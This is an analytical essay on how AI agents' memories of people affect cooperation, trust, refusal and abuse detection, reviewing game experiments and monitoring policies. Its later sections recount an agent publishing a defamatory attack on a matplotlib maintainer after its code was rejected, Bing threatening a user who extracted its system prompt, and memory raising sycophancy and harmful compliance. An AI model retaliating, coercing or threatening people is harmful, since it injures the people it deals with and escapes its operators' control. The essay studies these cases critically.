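To test whether long prompts were simply confusing small models, Liu and colleagues kept the trust-game prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only the last two rounds were real, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 97.4% of the time, up from 6.9% with its true history. Gemma-3-12B rose from 9.5% to 84.0% and GPT-OSS-20B from 3.4% to 36.3%. The low cooperation was therefore due mainly to what had happened in the 80 rounds rather than to the length of the prompt.

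The comparison with short memory is more striking, though the paper makes little of it. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 50.8% of the time when it saw only two real rounds, and nearly twice as often when 78 invented rounds of good conduct came before them. All five models tested cooperated more when shown the long invented history than when shown the short real one. The experiment suggests that the "memory curse" comes from bad records, and that a person with a good record might benefit from an agent that remembers more of it.

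Liu and colleagues filled the context window with good rounds. A memory system that favours emotional or negative entries, like the café simulation that gave bad memories extra weight, could instead fill it with quarrels. The agent could then act as if it had a long bad history with someone, even if their dealings had been fairly good.

In another test, the researchers paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the long memory always cooperated less, by between 10 and 28 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from the agents' roles rather than from memory, because the game gives its two roles different temptations, and the results list the short-memory agent as player 1 and the long-memory agent as player 2 for every model.

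The public goods game is a cleaner test because the same rules apply to every player. A single GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory cooperated 37.7% of the time, while the two long-memory agents playing alongside it cooperated 5.0% of the time. The gap was 22 points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma-3-12B and about 1 for Llama-4-Scout-17B. Long-memory agents didn't always lower the group's cooperation. Groups of Llama-4-Scout agents with mixed memories cooperated about 90% of the time, compared with 83% for groups in which every agent had a short memory.

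Liu and colleagues also counted cooperative words (such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive") and suspicious words (such as "betray", "risk" and "punish") in the reasoning that the agents wrote before each move. As the window grew from 2 rounds to 80, cooperative words became 7% to 57% rarer in all five models they analysed, while suspicious words stayed about level. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperative words fell from 36 per thousand to 15, and suspicious words from 14 to 13.

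That doesn't look much like growing vindictiveness. In one example with two visible rounds, a Gemma agent switched to cooperation to see whether its partner would follow. With 80 rounds visible, another Gemma agent noted that its partner always defected and saw no reason to change. It had stopped considering that its own move might alter the pattern. The word counts are weak evidence on their own, though. Agents stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about, so the language could be a result of the collapse in cooperation.

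Removing the written reasoning allowed a more direct test. Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated 6.9% of the time in the trust game with 80 rounds visible, cooperated 100% of the time when it had to answer without explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 8.0% to 85.2% in the traveller's dilemma. But for each of these models, the researchers chose the game where reasoning reduced cooperation most. In other cases, cooperation still fell without reasoning, from 96.8% to 25.3% for GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma and from 90.6% to 1.6% for GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game. Removing reasoning even lowered Gemma-3-12B's cooperation at 80 rounds of the public goods game, from 53% to zero. Reasoning makes the decline worse for some models, but the decline clearly can occur without it.

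Finally, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 samples of reasoning from the public goods game, selected because they considered the future. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in the three games outside the training data, including from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveller's dilemma.

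They interpret this as evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation. It may, but about 98% of the forward-looking samples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may largely have learned just to cooperate. They didn't test the retrained model against a partner that always defects. A model that cooperates whatever happens exceeds the limit of 1 − *c*/*b*, and anyone who noticed could exploit it.

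### How well the finding holds up

The count of 18 in 28 needs careful interpretation because it depends on a threshold. Liu and colleagues classed a setting as immune if cooperation stayed at 95% or more, and as cursed otherwise. Mistral-7B in the trust game therefore counts as cursed, although its cooperation only fell from 37.8% to 34.8%. The researchers also didn't apply the threshold strictly, since Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90.2% in the trust game and still counts as immune.

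However, memory would still appear to reduce cooperation even if the settings were sorted better. Between 2 and 80 rounds, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of the 18 cursed settings, and by 3 to 12 points in the other three, all using Mistral-7B.

Cooperation in the immune settings may not be a sign of forgiveness. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in essentially every round whenever they could see any history, so their records contained almost no defections to forgive. To find out how forgiving these models are, one would have to insert a defection and observe how they respond.

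All seven models are small or were already old when the paper came out, and each played only against copies of itself. Two copies are likely to misread a history in the same way, which could make feuds last longer than they would with a person. The games also leave out things people do, such as explaining themselves. An agent that deals with customers seldom reads a complete transcript of 80 exchanges, since its memory system picks out a few entries. The experiment is good evidence that a bad history can keep some models from cooperating long after the original cause, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a customer of a current product.

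### People with short memories

Liu and colleagues compare their result with an experiment on people, reported in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Its payoffs were the same as in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, divided by 100. Ma and colleagues put 368 students in Beijing into groups of eight. In each round, students played a random member of their group without knowing who it was. The screen showed them between zero and four of their most recent rounds with that partner, depending on the group, much as a memory system gives a model its notes.

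Without any history, cooperation fell to about 10%. With two rounds of history, it reached about 60% in the second half of the experiment, the highest of the five conditions. That was significantly higher than with no rounds or four, but not significantly higher than with one or three.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer clean record made students less likely to break off mutual cooperation for a quick gain. But past defections weighed more heavily than past cooperation, and increasingly so in a longer record. They fitted a formula for the chance that a student who responds to the partner's record will cooperate:

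(*n*/*L*)^(0.097 *L*) × (1 − 0.30^*L*)

Here *L* is the number of rounds on the screen and *n* is the number in which the partner cooperated. If the partner always cooperated, the chance of cooperation rises from 70% for one round to 91% for two and 99% for four. If the partner defected half the time, it falls slightly, from 80% for two rounds to 76% for four. More memory therefore helps partners with clean records and hurts those with mixed ones, which is roughly what the invented histories suggested about language models.

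The parallel between the students and the language models has limits. Liu and colleagues describe the students as overwhelmed by an excessively long memory and prone to grudges, but the longest memory in the experiment was four rounds, a length at which most of the language models were still doing well. Ma and colleagues did find that when the screen showed only defections by a partner, students were more willing to try cooperating again if it showed one round rather than several. This fits the idea that forgetting can work as a kind of forgiveness, but it is weak evidence about people who remember each other for years.

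### Reputations that carry over between games

In these experiments, a history is a list of moves. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), the agents instead wrote notes about each other in words, which is closer to what a commercial memory system stores. They played Avalon, a party game in which a minority of players are secretly on the evil side. A leader proposes a team for each mission, the players vote on it, and evil players on the team can sabotage the mission.

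Five agents, all running on GPT-5.1, played 50 games in a row under fixed names. After each game they learned who had been evil and wrote a short observation about every other player, which they could read in later games. The software assigned roles at random in each game, so a player's past roles did not predict their current one.

Past games influenced which players the agents put on teams. Ellawela counted the positive words, such as "trustworthy" and "reliable", that each player had received by game 20. Alice led with 76 and Eve was last with 29. In games 21 to 50, the two players with the best reputations got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that went to the two with the worst. The difference was still 38% after excluding cases where leaders picked themselves.

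Agents treated particular individuals better, apparently because of stored notes, which comes close to a stance as defined earlier. But the notes may mostly have reflected which roles players happened to draw. Agents called Alice "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she had a good role and only once after she had an evil one, so a player who drew good roles early on would get more favorable notes. Real differences in character are unlikely because all the agents ran on the same model.

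Another possible explanation is that models tend to pick certain names, and Alice came first in the list of players. Ellawela also ran 60 games without memory, which could have shown whether Alice was popular there too, but the paper reports only who won them. The evil team won 48 of those 60 games, compared with 40 of 60 in matching games with memory, a gap that could be chance. With only one group of five players, the 46% is suggestive at best.

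By game 35, some agents were warning against relying on the past. Bob told the others that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", and Eve wanted to avoid reusing trusted pairs. They were right, because roles were random, but they also had the worst reputations and so the most to gain from a fresh start. Evil players could also exploit trust by letting early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games where agents had a medium or high reasoning budget, compared with 27 of 76 five-player games with a low budget.

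### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 80-round experiment on the most capable models. The closest test is a small one in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. All the recent models defected almost every time in one-off games. When they met the same partner repeatedly, their average payoff rose from 7% to 59% of the way from the payoff for universal defection to the payoff for universal cooperation. Changing how many past rounds the models could see made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner. But *CoopEval* only compared windows of two, three and four rounds, and most of the older models also did well in that range. With changing partners, where reputation among third parties is also involved, shorter windows went with more cooperation.

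Studies of how models react to a defection disagree. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2025 work by Fontana and colleagues that found earlier models more forgiving than people, while Liu and colleagues cite a study by Akata and colleagues, published the same year, in which models often became unforgiving after a defection. The most extensive recent figures come from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models. These are the rates at which some of them cooperated, depending on the partner's previous move:

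| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 points by defecting once against a cooperator and loses 3 points by returning to cooperation against a partner who retaliates. A player could therefore forgive a third of defections without encouraging more, and most of these models forgave far fewer. But much of the testing was against fixed strategies, including one that always defects, and it is sensible not to cooperate with that strategy. The games also had a known last round, and each frontier model played each fixed strategy only once per game.

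Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and the Claude models "strict reciprocators", but the distinction is shaky. Affonso classes GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator although it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. More importantly, tit-for-tat would score zero in the right-hand column, yet it holds no grudges, since it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. The measure doesn't capture what a model does after its partner returns to cooperation, which is when a grudge would show.

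Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour suggests that the set-up can matter as much as the model, so labels of this kind may mislead. With Affonso's prompts, the model rarely cooperated, and did so slightly more often after a defection. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in almost every round whenever it could see some history. Liu's agents expected the game to continue and had instructions to think about the long run, whereas Affonso's knew it would end after ten rounds.

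Agents in a study can also retaliate because they were instructed to. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that Gemini Pro agents stopped giving weight to the other side's payoff almost immediately after that side broke a cooperative pattern. However, the prompt they print for one of their two games includes an instruction to punish a partner who exploits the agent.

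Letting agents talk seems to make them more forgiving. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with a neutral persona played harsh versions of tit-for-tat when they couldn't send messages. When they could, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. The paper's explanation is that messages help an agent tell an accident from an attempt to exploit it. If so, a note that records why something went wrong should harm cooperation less than one that records only that it did. Responses to exploitation also vary widely by model. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), where agents could also apologise and pay compensation, agents exploited by a partner then defected in 59 of 60 trials with Mistral, 39 with Gemini, 28 with Claude and 2 with GPT-5.5.

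Developers replace these models every few months but usually keep the stored records. Affonso found that GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini, a later small model from the same company, cooperated 6.3% of the time. An agent could therefore treat someone quite differently after an update, even if its records of that person haven't changed.

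## What remembering a person is good for, and how trust is exploited

An AI agent with no records of people could never hold a grudge, but it would also treat a customer of ten years the same as someone who defrauded it yesterday.

### Help that continues from one session to the next

In everyday use, memory saves people from repeating themselves. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists goals, constraints, projects and earlier decisions as things users would otherwise have to explain each time.

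Memory can also make an agent's answers safer. Suppose someone writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a former colleague, and on Thursday asks in a new chat how to find out where a person lives. Thursday's question looks ordinary to an agent that doesn't remember Monday's conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" for such cases, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for the purpose. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

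OpenAI tested the notes, together with new training on how to use them, in simulated high-risk cases that ran over several conversations. Safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates and deliberately chose difficult cases, so these figures don't show how many dangerous answers the notes prevent in ordinary use. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes about people in distress.

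### Abuse spread over several sessions

A person who wants help with something harmful can divide it into requests that each look innocent and make them on different days. For a rough calculation of how much memory helps, suppose that one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and that each of five requests is four times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Any one request raises the chance that the user is an attacker from 0.1% to only 0.4%. If the agent can connect all five, the odds are multiplied by 4⁵ = 1,024, from 1:999 to 1,024:999, which is a chance of about 51%. An agent that resets between sessions has only the current request to judge by, so its estimate stays at 0.4%.

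The calculation overstates the effect because it treats the requests as independent. A security researcher also asks questions in series, so the fifth question is weaker evidence of bad intent than the first. But even much weaker evidence adds up if someone keeps a record of the requests.

AI companies already connect separate requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account. This can reveal an automated influence operation whose messages look harmless one at a time. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff who review a flagged conversation also consider the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. This makes it harder to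 start again under a new name, the problem Friedman and Resnick analysed.

To detect this kind of misuse, someone has to store the conversations. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 model. It argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then immediately discarding it isn't enough. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 30 days.

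Many companies in regulated industries couldn't accept the policy. Anthropic's new arrangement lets them keep the data in their own cloud storage, where automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and alert the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem but its staff can't read the conversation.

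These monitoring systems run alongside the model. Anthropic says that its storage and review options don't change the model's behaviour, so an alert doesn't by itself make the next reply colder. A company can therefore detect repeated abuse without putting a judgement of the user into the agent's context window.

### How likely abuse has to be before an agent refuses

Suppose that serving an honest person is worth *V*, serving an abuser costs *L*, and refusing is worth nothing either way. If the probability of abuse is *p*, serving is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* on average. That is negative, and refusing is better, when

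*p* > *V*/(*V* + *L*).

With *V* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 10%. If an agent refused everyone with a 5% chance of being an abuser, it would turn away 19 honest people for each abuser it stopped, losing 19 units of value to avoid a loss of 9.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains an informal version of this rule. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to cause harm. By the formula, declining makes sense if the harm is at least 999 times as large as the benefit to an honest user in the first case, or 999,999 times in the second. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean harm, which the formula allows only if *L*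 is smaller than *V*.

A refusal can also harm the honest person, for example when they have nowhere else to claim a benefit. If that harm is *R*, the threshold rises to (*V* + *R*)/(*V* + *R* + *L*). With *R* = 2, it is 25% instead of 10%.

A milder response usually needs less suspicion, because it costs honest people less. Suppose that asking for confirmation costs an honest person *k* in time and trouble, and stops a share *s* of abusers. Asking is better than serving straight away when the abuse it prevents, *psL*, is greater than the trouble it causes, (1 − *p*)*k*. That gives

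*p* > *k*/(*k* + *sL*).

If *k* = 0.1 and the question stops half of abusers, the threshold for asking it is 0.1/4.6, or about 2%. This is lower than the threshold for refusal as long as *s* is greater than *k*/*V*. The question easily meets this condition because it stops 50% of abuse and uses up 10% of an honest person's benefit. A tedious form that any fraudster can fill in would not meet it.

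Being able to ask also raises the threshold for refusing. Refusal now has to be better than asking, which requires

*p* > (*V* − *k*)/(*V* − *k* + (1 − *s*)*L*),

or about 17% with these numbers. An agent that can only serve or refuse will turn away people between 10% and 17% whom it would do better to question. Developers can offer other intermediate steps too. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses to "warn, throttle, or suspend" users who repeatedly break the rules, where throttling means limiting how much they can use the service.

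### What a good or bad record changes

A record of someone's past affects the decision by changing *p*. Suppose a shop's agent handles claims for lost parcels, 3% of the claims are fraudulent, and the costs are the same as above. The example uses invented figures for how common each record is.

| The customer's record | How common among fraudsters, compared with honest customers | Chance of fraud | Best response |
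|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | Ask for confirmation |
| Two years of orders without a dispute | A quarter as common | 0.8% | Refund at once |
| Two earlier claims that the courier's photographs contradicted | Eight times as common | 20% | Refuse |
| "Hostile" | Equally common | 3% | Ask for confirmation |

The reliable customer's reward is to skip a check that strangers have to pass. If the agent forgot everyone, this customer would have to confirm every claim, and the customer whose claims were contradicted would get the same easy question. Honest people also get angry about lost parcels, so an agent that refused because of the word "hostile" would be making a mistake even if the customer really had been hostile.

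There is little published evidence that commercial agents reward reliability in this way. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list a Cyber Verification Program and identity verification, but judging by their names, these seem to check who someone is more than how they have behaved. Better evidence comes from games, such as Ma and colleagues' experiment, in which students cooperated more readily with a partner who had a longer clean record.

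### Exploiting a good record

If a good record lets someone skip checks, dishonest people have a reason to build one or steal one. A fraudster can place small orders for two years and then report an expensive parcel lost, much as evil players in Ellawela's Avalon games sometimes held back their sabotage. Someone who takes over an account gets its record immediately. Anthropic mentions stolen business logins as a kind of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring.

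An agent can limit the damage by recalculating, for each request, the chance of fraud above which it should refuse. A 0.8% chance is low enough for an ordinary refund. But if the same customer asks for something that would do 999 times as much harm if misused as it would do good if used honestly, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and two good years aren't enough to meet it. A note that only labels the customer "trusted" makes this harder because it leaves out what the customer was trusted with.

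Language models don't seem to make this adjustment reliably. Zhang and colleagues measured how often six models complied with harmful requests, first without memory and then with stored context about the user, using four memory systems. They report that average compliance rose from 3.9% without memory to between 18.2% and 24.6% with it, depending on the memory system. Their detailed results give slightly different averages, about 3% and 19% to 23%, but the increase is large either way. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every request without memory. With memory, GPT-5.1 complied with 11% to 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with about 18% to 22%.

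The requests came from a benchmark built to expose this weakness, so the rates don't predict how often people get harmful help in practice. Newer models may also resist better. Still, a model can evidently help someone it remembers with a harmful request that it would refuse from a stranger.

Zhang and colleagues also built MemGate, a small neural network that adjusts the relevance scores so that related but unsuitable memories rank lower before the main model reads them. With GPT-4o-mini running in OpenClaw, MemGate reduced compliance with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%. The agent's score on a test of long-term recall rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

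### Agents that save what they agreed with

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In a chat without memory, it ends when the chat does. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that take notes carry sycophancy into later sessions.

Each of the 1,600 tasks has two chats. In the first, a scripted user makes a questionable claim over five messages. The software then deletes the conversation but keeps any notes the agent chose to save. In the second chat, the agent gets three neutral questions whose answers the claim could affect. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and wanted to keep everything, under a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as a preference. In the second chat, when the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client,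 the agent advised the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

The tasks came from 100 claims, each phrased four ways and spread over the first chat in four ways. Half the claims came from PersistBench, a benchmark on when agents should forget, and half from situations people had posted on an advice forum. Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 models, each in two open-source agent systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Another model judged the answers.

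Agents that had saved the claim relied on it later in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when they hadn't saved it. The agents chose what to save, so some of the gap could come from their saving claims they already found convincing. But the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task, and 25 points within the same combination of model and agent system. All 32 combinations sided with the user more often after saving. The notes probably caused much of the difference, though the exact size of their effect is uncertain. On a sample of 50 tasks, the judge's scores were within one point of a human's for 88% of answers, but one point on the five-point scale can turn a pass into a failure.

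The agents also tended to make the claims firmer when saving them. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a fact or a standing procedure. In 25% of runs, it omitted the claim's source. This could affect people who never use the agent. If a user complains that a supplier lied to them, and the agent saves "supplier is dishonest" without a source, the agent's record presents one side of a quarrel as fact.

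Newer models do much better. In Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 relied on the user's claim in 70.8% of runs, while its successor GPT-6 Sol did so in 15.2%. But across the latest models from four developers, the rate was still 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim to memory, compared with 16.8% when it hadn't. The surrounding software also matters. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw.

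Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. In Hermes-Agent, the model relied on the claim in 36.3% of runs when the later questions were on the same subject. When the user took the claim back in conversation, the rate fell only to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note lowered the rate to 30.3%, and telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified lowered it to 27.8%. A strong instruction not to save such claims reduced failures across all subjects to about the level of runs with nothing saved.

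In *Recalling Too Well*, three memory systems produced two to four times as much strict sycophancy on science questions as simply showing the model its old chats. One possible reason is that a transcript shows a claim in the user's own words, with the agent's objections next to it, whereas a memory system may extract the claim and lose the rest.

### Whether to keep judgements of people at all

The simplest way to protect people from unfair records is to keep no judgements of them. Nobody would then get a worse answer because of a namesake's unpaid bill, a trait the model invented or one bad afternoon, and nobody could spend two years earning trust in order to abuse it. Models are also poor at using such notes. They can overweight an old quarrel, and a file that makes the user look trustworthy can lead them to agree to requests they would otherwise refuse.

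However, forgetting everything protects wrongdoers as well as the wrongly accused. The customer who made false claims for lost parcels starts with a clean record each time, and other customers face higher prices or more checks as a result. Someone who splits a dangerous request across five days never looks suspicious. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that defences against bad memories can also discard legitimate ones that would have improved later decisions.

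How much weight the wrongly accused should get depends partly on how many there are. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. The true number of mistaken bans is probably higher, since few people appealed, but the 11% can't be applied to everyone else because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Some of the bans were for using Claude in an unsupported region, which has little to do with abuse. Even so, tens of thousands of people lost their accounts by mistake, at a company with a review process. They at least knew about the ban and could appeal it, but a person with a bad note in an agent's private memory has no decision to appeal.

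Much of the disagreement goes away if agents record what a person did and leave out judgments of character. "Reported a parcel lost on 3 March; the courier's photograph shows it at the door" preserves the evidence that changes the odds of fraud. It also lets the customer explain that a neighbour took the parcel, whereas the label "dishonest" gives them nothing specific to answer. A model can still read those two facts and jump to the same verdict. But if the verdict isn't stored, a mistake lasts for one session instead of potentially shaping every later one.

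The case for keeping a record is strongest where the possible harm is large, as with threats of violence, and weakest for rudeness. An agent can become more careful during an argument without saving anything. In one example from Anthropic's guidance for Claude, a user asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister, and Claude may stay wary "for the remainder of the interaction" even if the user claims to be joking. A threat like that might justify keeping a record after the conversation ends, but an angry message about a double charge would not.

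The same guidance is relevant to the customer who got a curt reply in June. Anthropic wants Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is holding back, though it needn't say why. An agent following that rule could still have misjudged the customer, but it would have had to tell them that its answer was incomplete.

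## When a bad record leads to retaliation

An agent can withhold help from someone by refusing them or quietly giving them a worse answer. An agent that can publish text can also actively harm someone, as one did in February 2026.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that coding agents had been sending the project so many poor contributions that it began requiring any new code to involve a human who understood it. When an account called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement, Shambaugh identified it as an AI agent and closed the request. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source system that keeps its memory in text files.

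The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than fixing it himself would have taken, because he wanted to give a new programmer an easy way into the project.

The agent searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work, and published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and of closing the request because he feared AI would make him worthless. According to Shambaugh, it presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. The agent then linked to the post in the closed request.

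In a second post the same day, *Two Hours of War* (MJ Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed the closure under "Obstacle encountered" and its attack under "Counterattack". Its main complaint was that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from Shambaugh but rejected the agent's 36% speedup, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. In making this comparison, the agent ignored Shambaugh's reason for closing the request. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

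The agent later apologised in the discussion and in another post, but it left the attack online. It also kept sending code to other projects.

### What the operator's account settled

Many readers doubted that an agent had done this by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that nobody could tell from the public evidence whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had recently turned out to be human. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well behave like this unprompted, but pointed out that an owner could easily prompt it to. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its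 prompt.

Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found that it had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight. The attack came eight hours in. The activity pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about who chose the attack, because an operator could have sent a single instruction during the run.

The operator then came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, they described a social experiment in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. They switched between models from several companies so no one company could see everything the agent did. They usually answered its reports in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh's profile and said they hadn't read the post before it went up. One garbled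 sentence reads as though they did tell the agent what to say, but the denials around it suggest that a "not" is missing. When the agent reported the bad reaction, they told it to act more professionally. They left it running until six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

The operator supplied the agent's personality file and posted on its blog, which shows that they controlled it. That makes it hard to believe there was no agent. But they released no log of their own messages, and they had an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These figures are one well-informed person's guesses, and they still leave a 25% chance that a human made the decision in the most famous case of an agent retaliating against a person.

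### Why the agent might have attacked

If the operator didn't order the attack, the personality file is an obvious possible cause. At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent reads a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, to push back against humans who tried to intimidate it, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained nothing about revenge, and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

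Nobody has established who wrote the most combative lines. Some passages have spelling that looks human, while others resemble AI writing. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. If the agent added that line before the refusal, it made itself more combative towards anyone who might turn it down, not just Shambaugh.

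Ordinary instructions could have had a similar effect. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) compared six frontier models with and without memories of earlier, harmless sessions. After users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks, partly because of how they wrote their notes and partly because of how they applied them. "You respond, dont ask me" is this kind of instruction. An agent that saved it as a general rule would have had no reason to check with its operator before publishing an attack on someone, though it is unknown whether MJ Rathbun saved it that way.

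The attack may also have been an imitation of human writing. Language models learn from text that includes many angry posts by programmers whose work was rejected. When a model plays an opinionated character whose work is refused because of what the character is, a post about discrimination is a likely continuation. This would explain how the agent described Shambaugh's private insecurities in such detail without any evidence of them. Shambaugh considers it irrelevant that agents are only playing characters, and he is right that the harm is real either way. But the cause matters for prevention. If the agent was continuing a familiar kind of story, a refusal on technical grounds might have led to a milder reply than a refusal based on its identity.

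Finally, the attack may have been an attempt to get a decision reversed, which would make it closer to coercion than to retaliation. Shambaugh was blocking the agent's task, and the agent posted the link where he and the other maintainers would see it, with a demand that they judge the code and not the coder. *Two Hours of War* supports both readings. The agent considered appealing to other maintainers, which would serve the task, but it also valued having made a permanent record of "bad behavior", which would have harmed Shambaugh even if he had given in. The agent's summary is weak evidence about causes, though, because a model wrote it afterwards in the same combative style.

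Researchers could separate these explanations by running the agent many times from the same starting point and changing one thing at a time, such as the personality file or the stated reason for the refusal. They can't do this exactly for MJ Rathbun, because the AI Incident Database lists its model as unknown, but they could run the test with current models and the published file.

### Whether this was a lasting stance

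The hostility was brief. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". That plan could have become a lasting stance, but the agent apologised within the same 59-hour run and made no other attacks. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account stopped posting. To find out whether a grudge survived the apology, someone would have had to compare how the agent treated Shambaugh's later decisions with how it treated a stranger's.

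The attack also didn't depend on an old record of him. The refusal was hours old at most, and the agent found the rest of its material by searching. It retaliated by compiling a bad record of him and publishing it, but the case doesn't show an agent holding a complaint against someone for months.

The agent's post outlasted its hostility. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to the post. He also worried about software that would read it, such as a chatbot reviewing his job application for a future employer. AI had already added another error to the record. An Ars Technica article about the incident included quotations that Shambaugh never wrote. According to 404 Media, one of the site's reporters explained that he had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for the original. Ars Technica withdrew the article.

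An older case shows how public text can take the place of memory. In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, it searched the web, found what he had done and called him a threat. It said its rules were more important than not harming him. In another exchange that month, it threatened to expose his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree.

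Bing had no private memory of von Hagen and no means of carrying out its threat. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, and the model is long obsolete. But as long as his posts were online and the chatbot could search, each new session could find his offence again, so clearing its memory would have made no difference. MJ Rathbun's post could likewise turn agents that have never dealt with Shambaugh against him. Something similar happened to the journalist Kevin Roose, whom later models described in unfriendly terms after he wrote about his own strange conversation with Bing.

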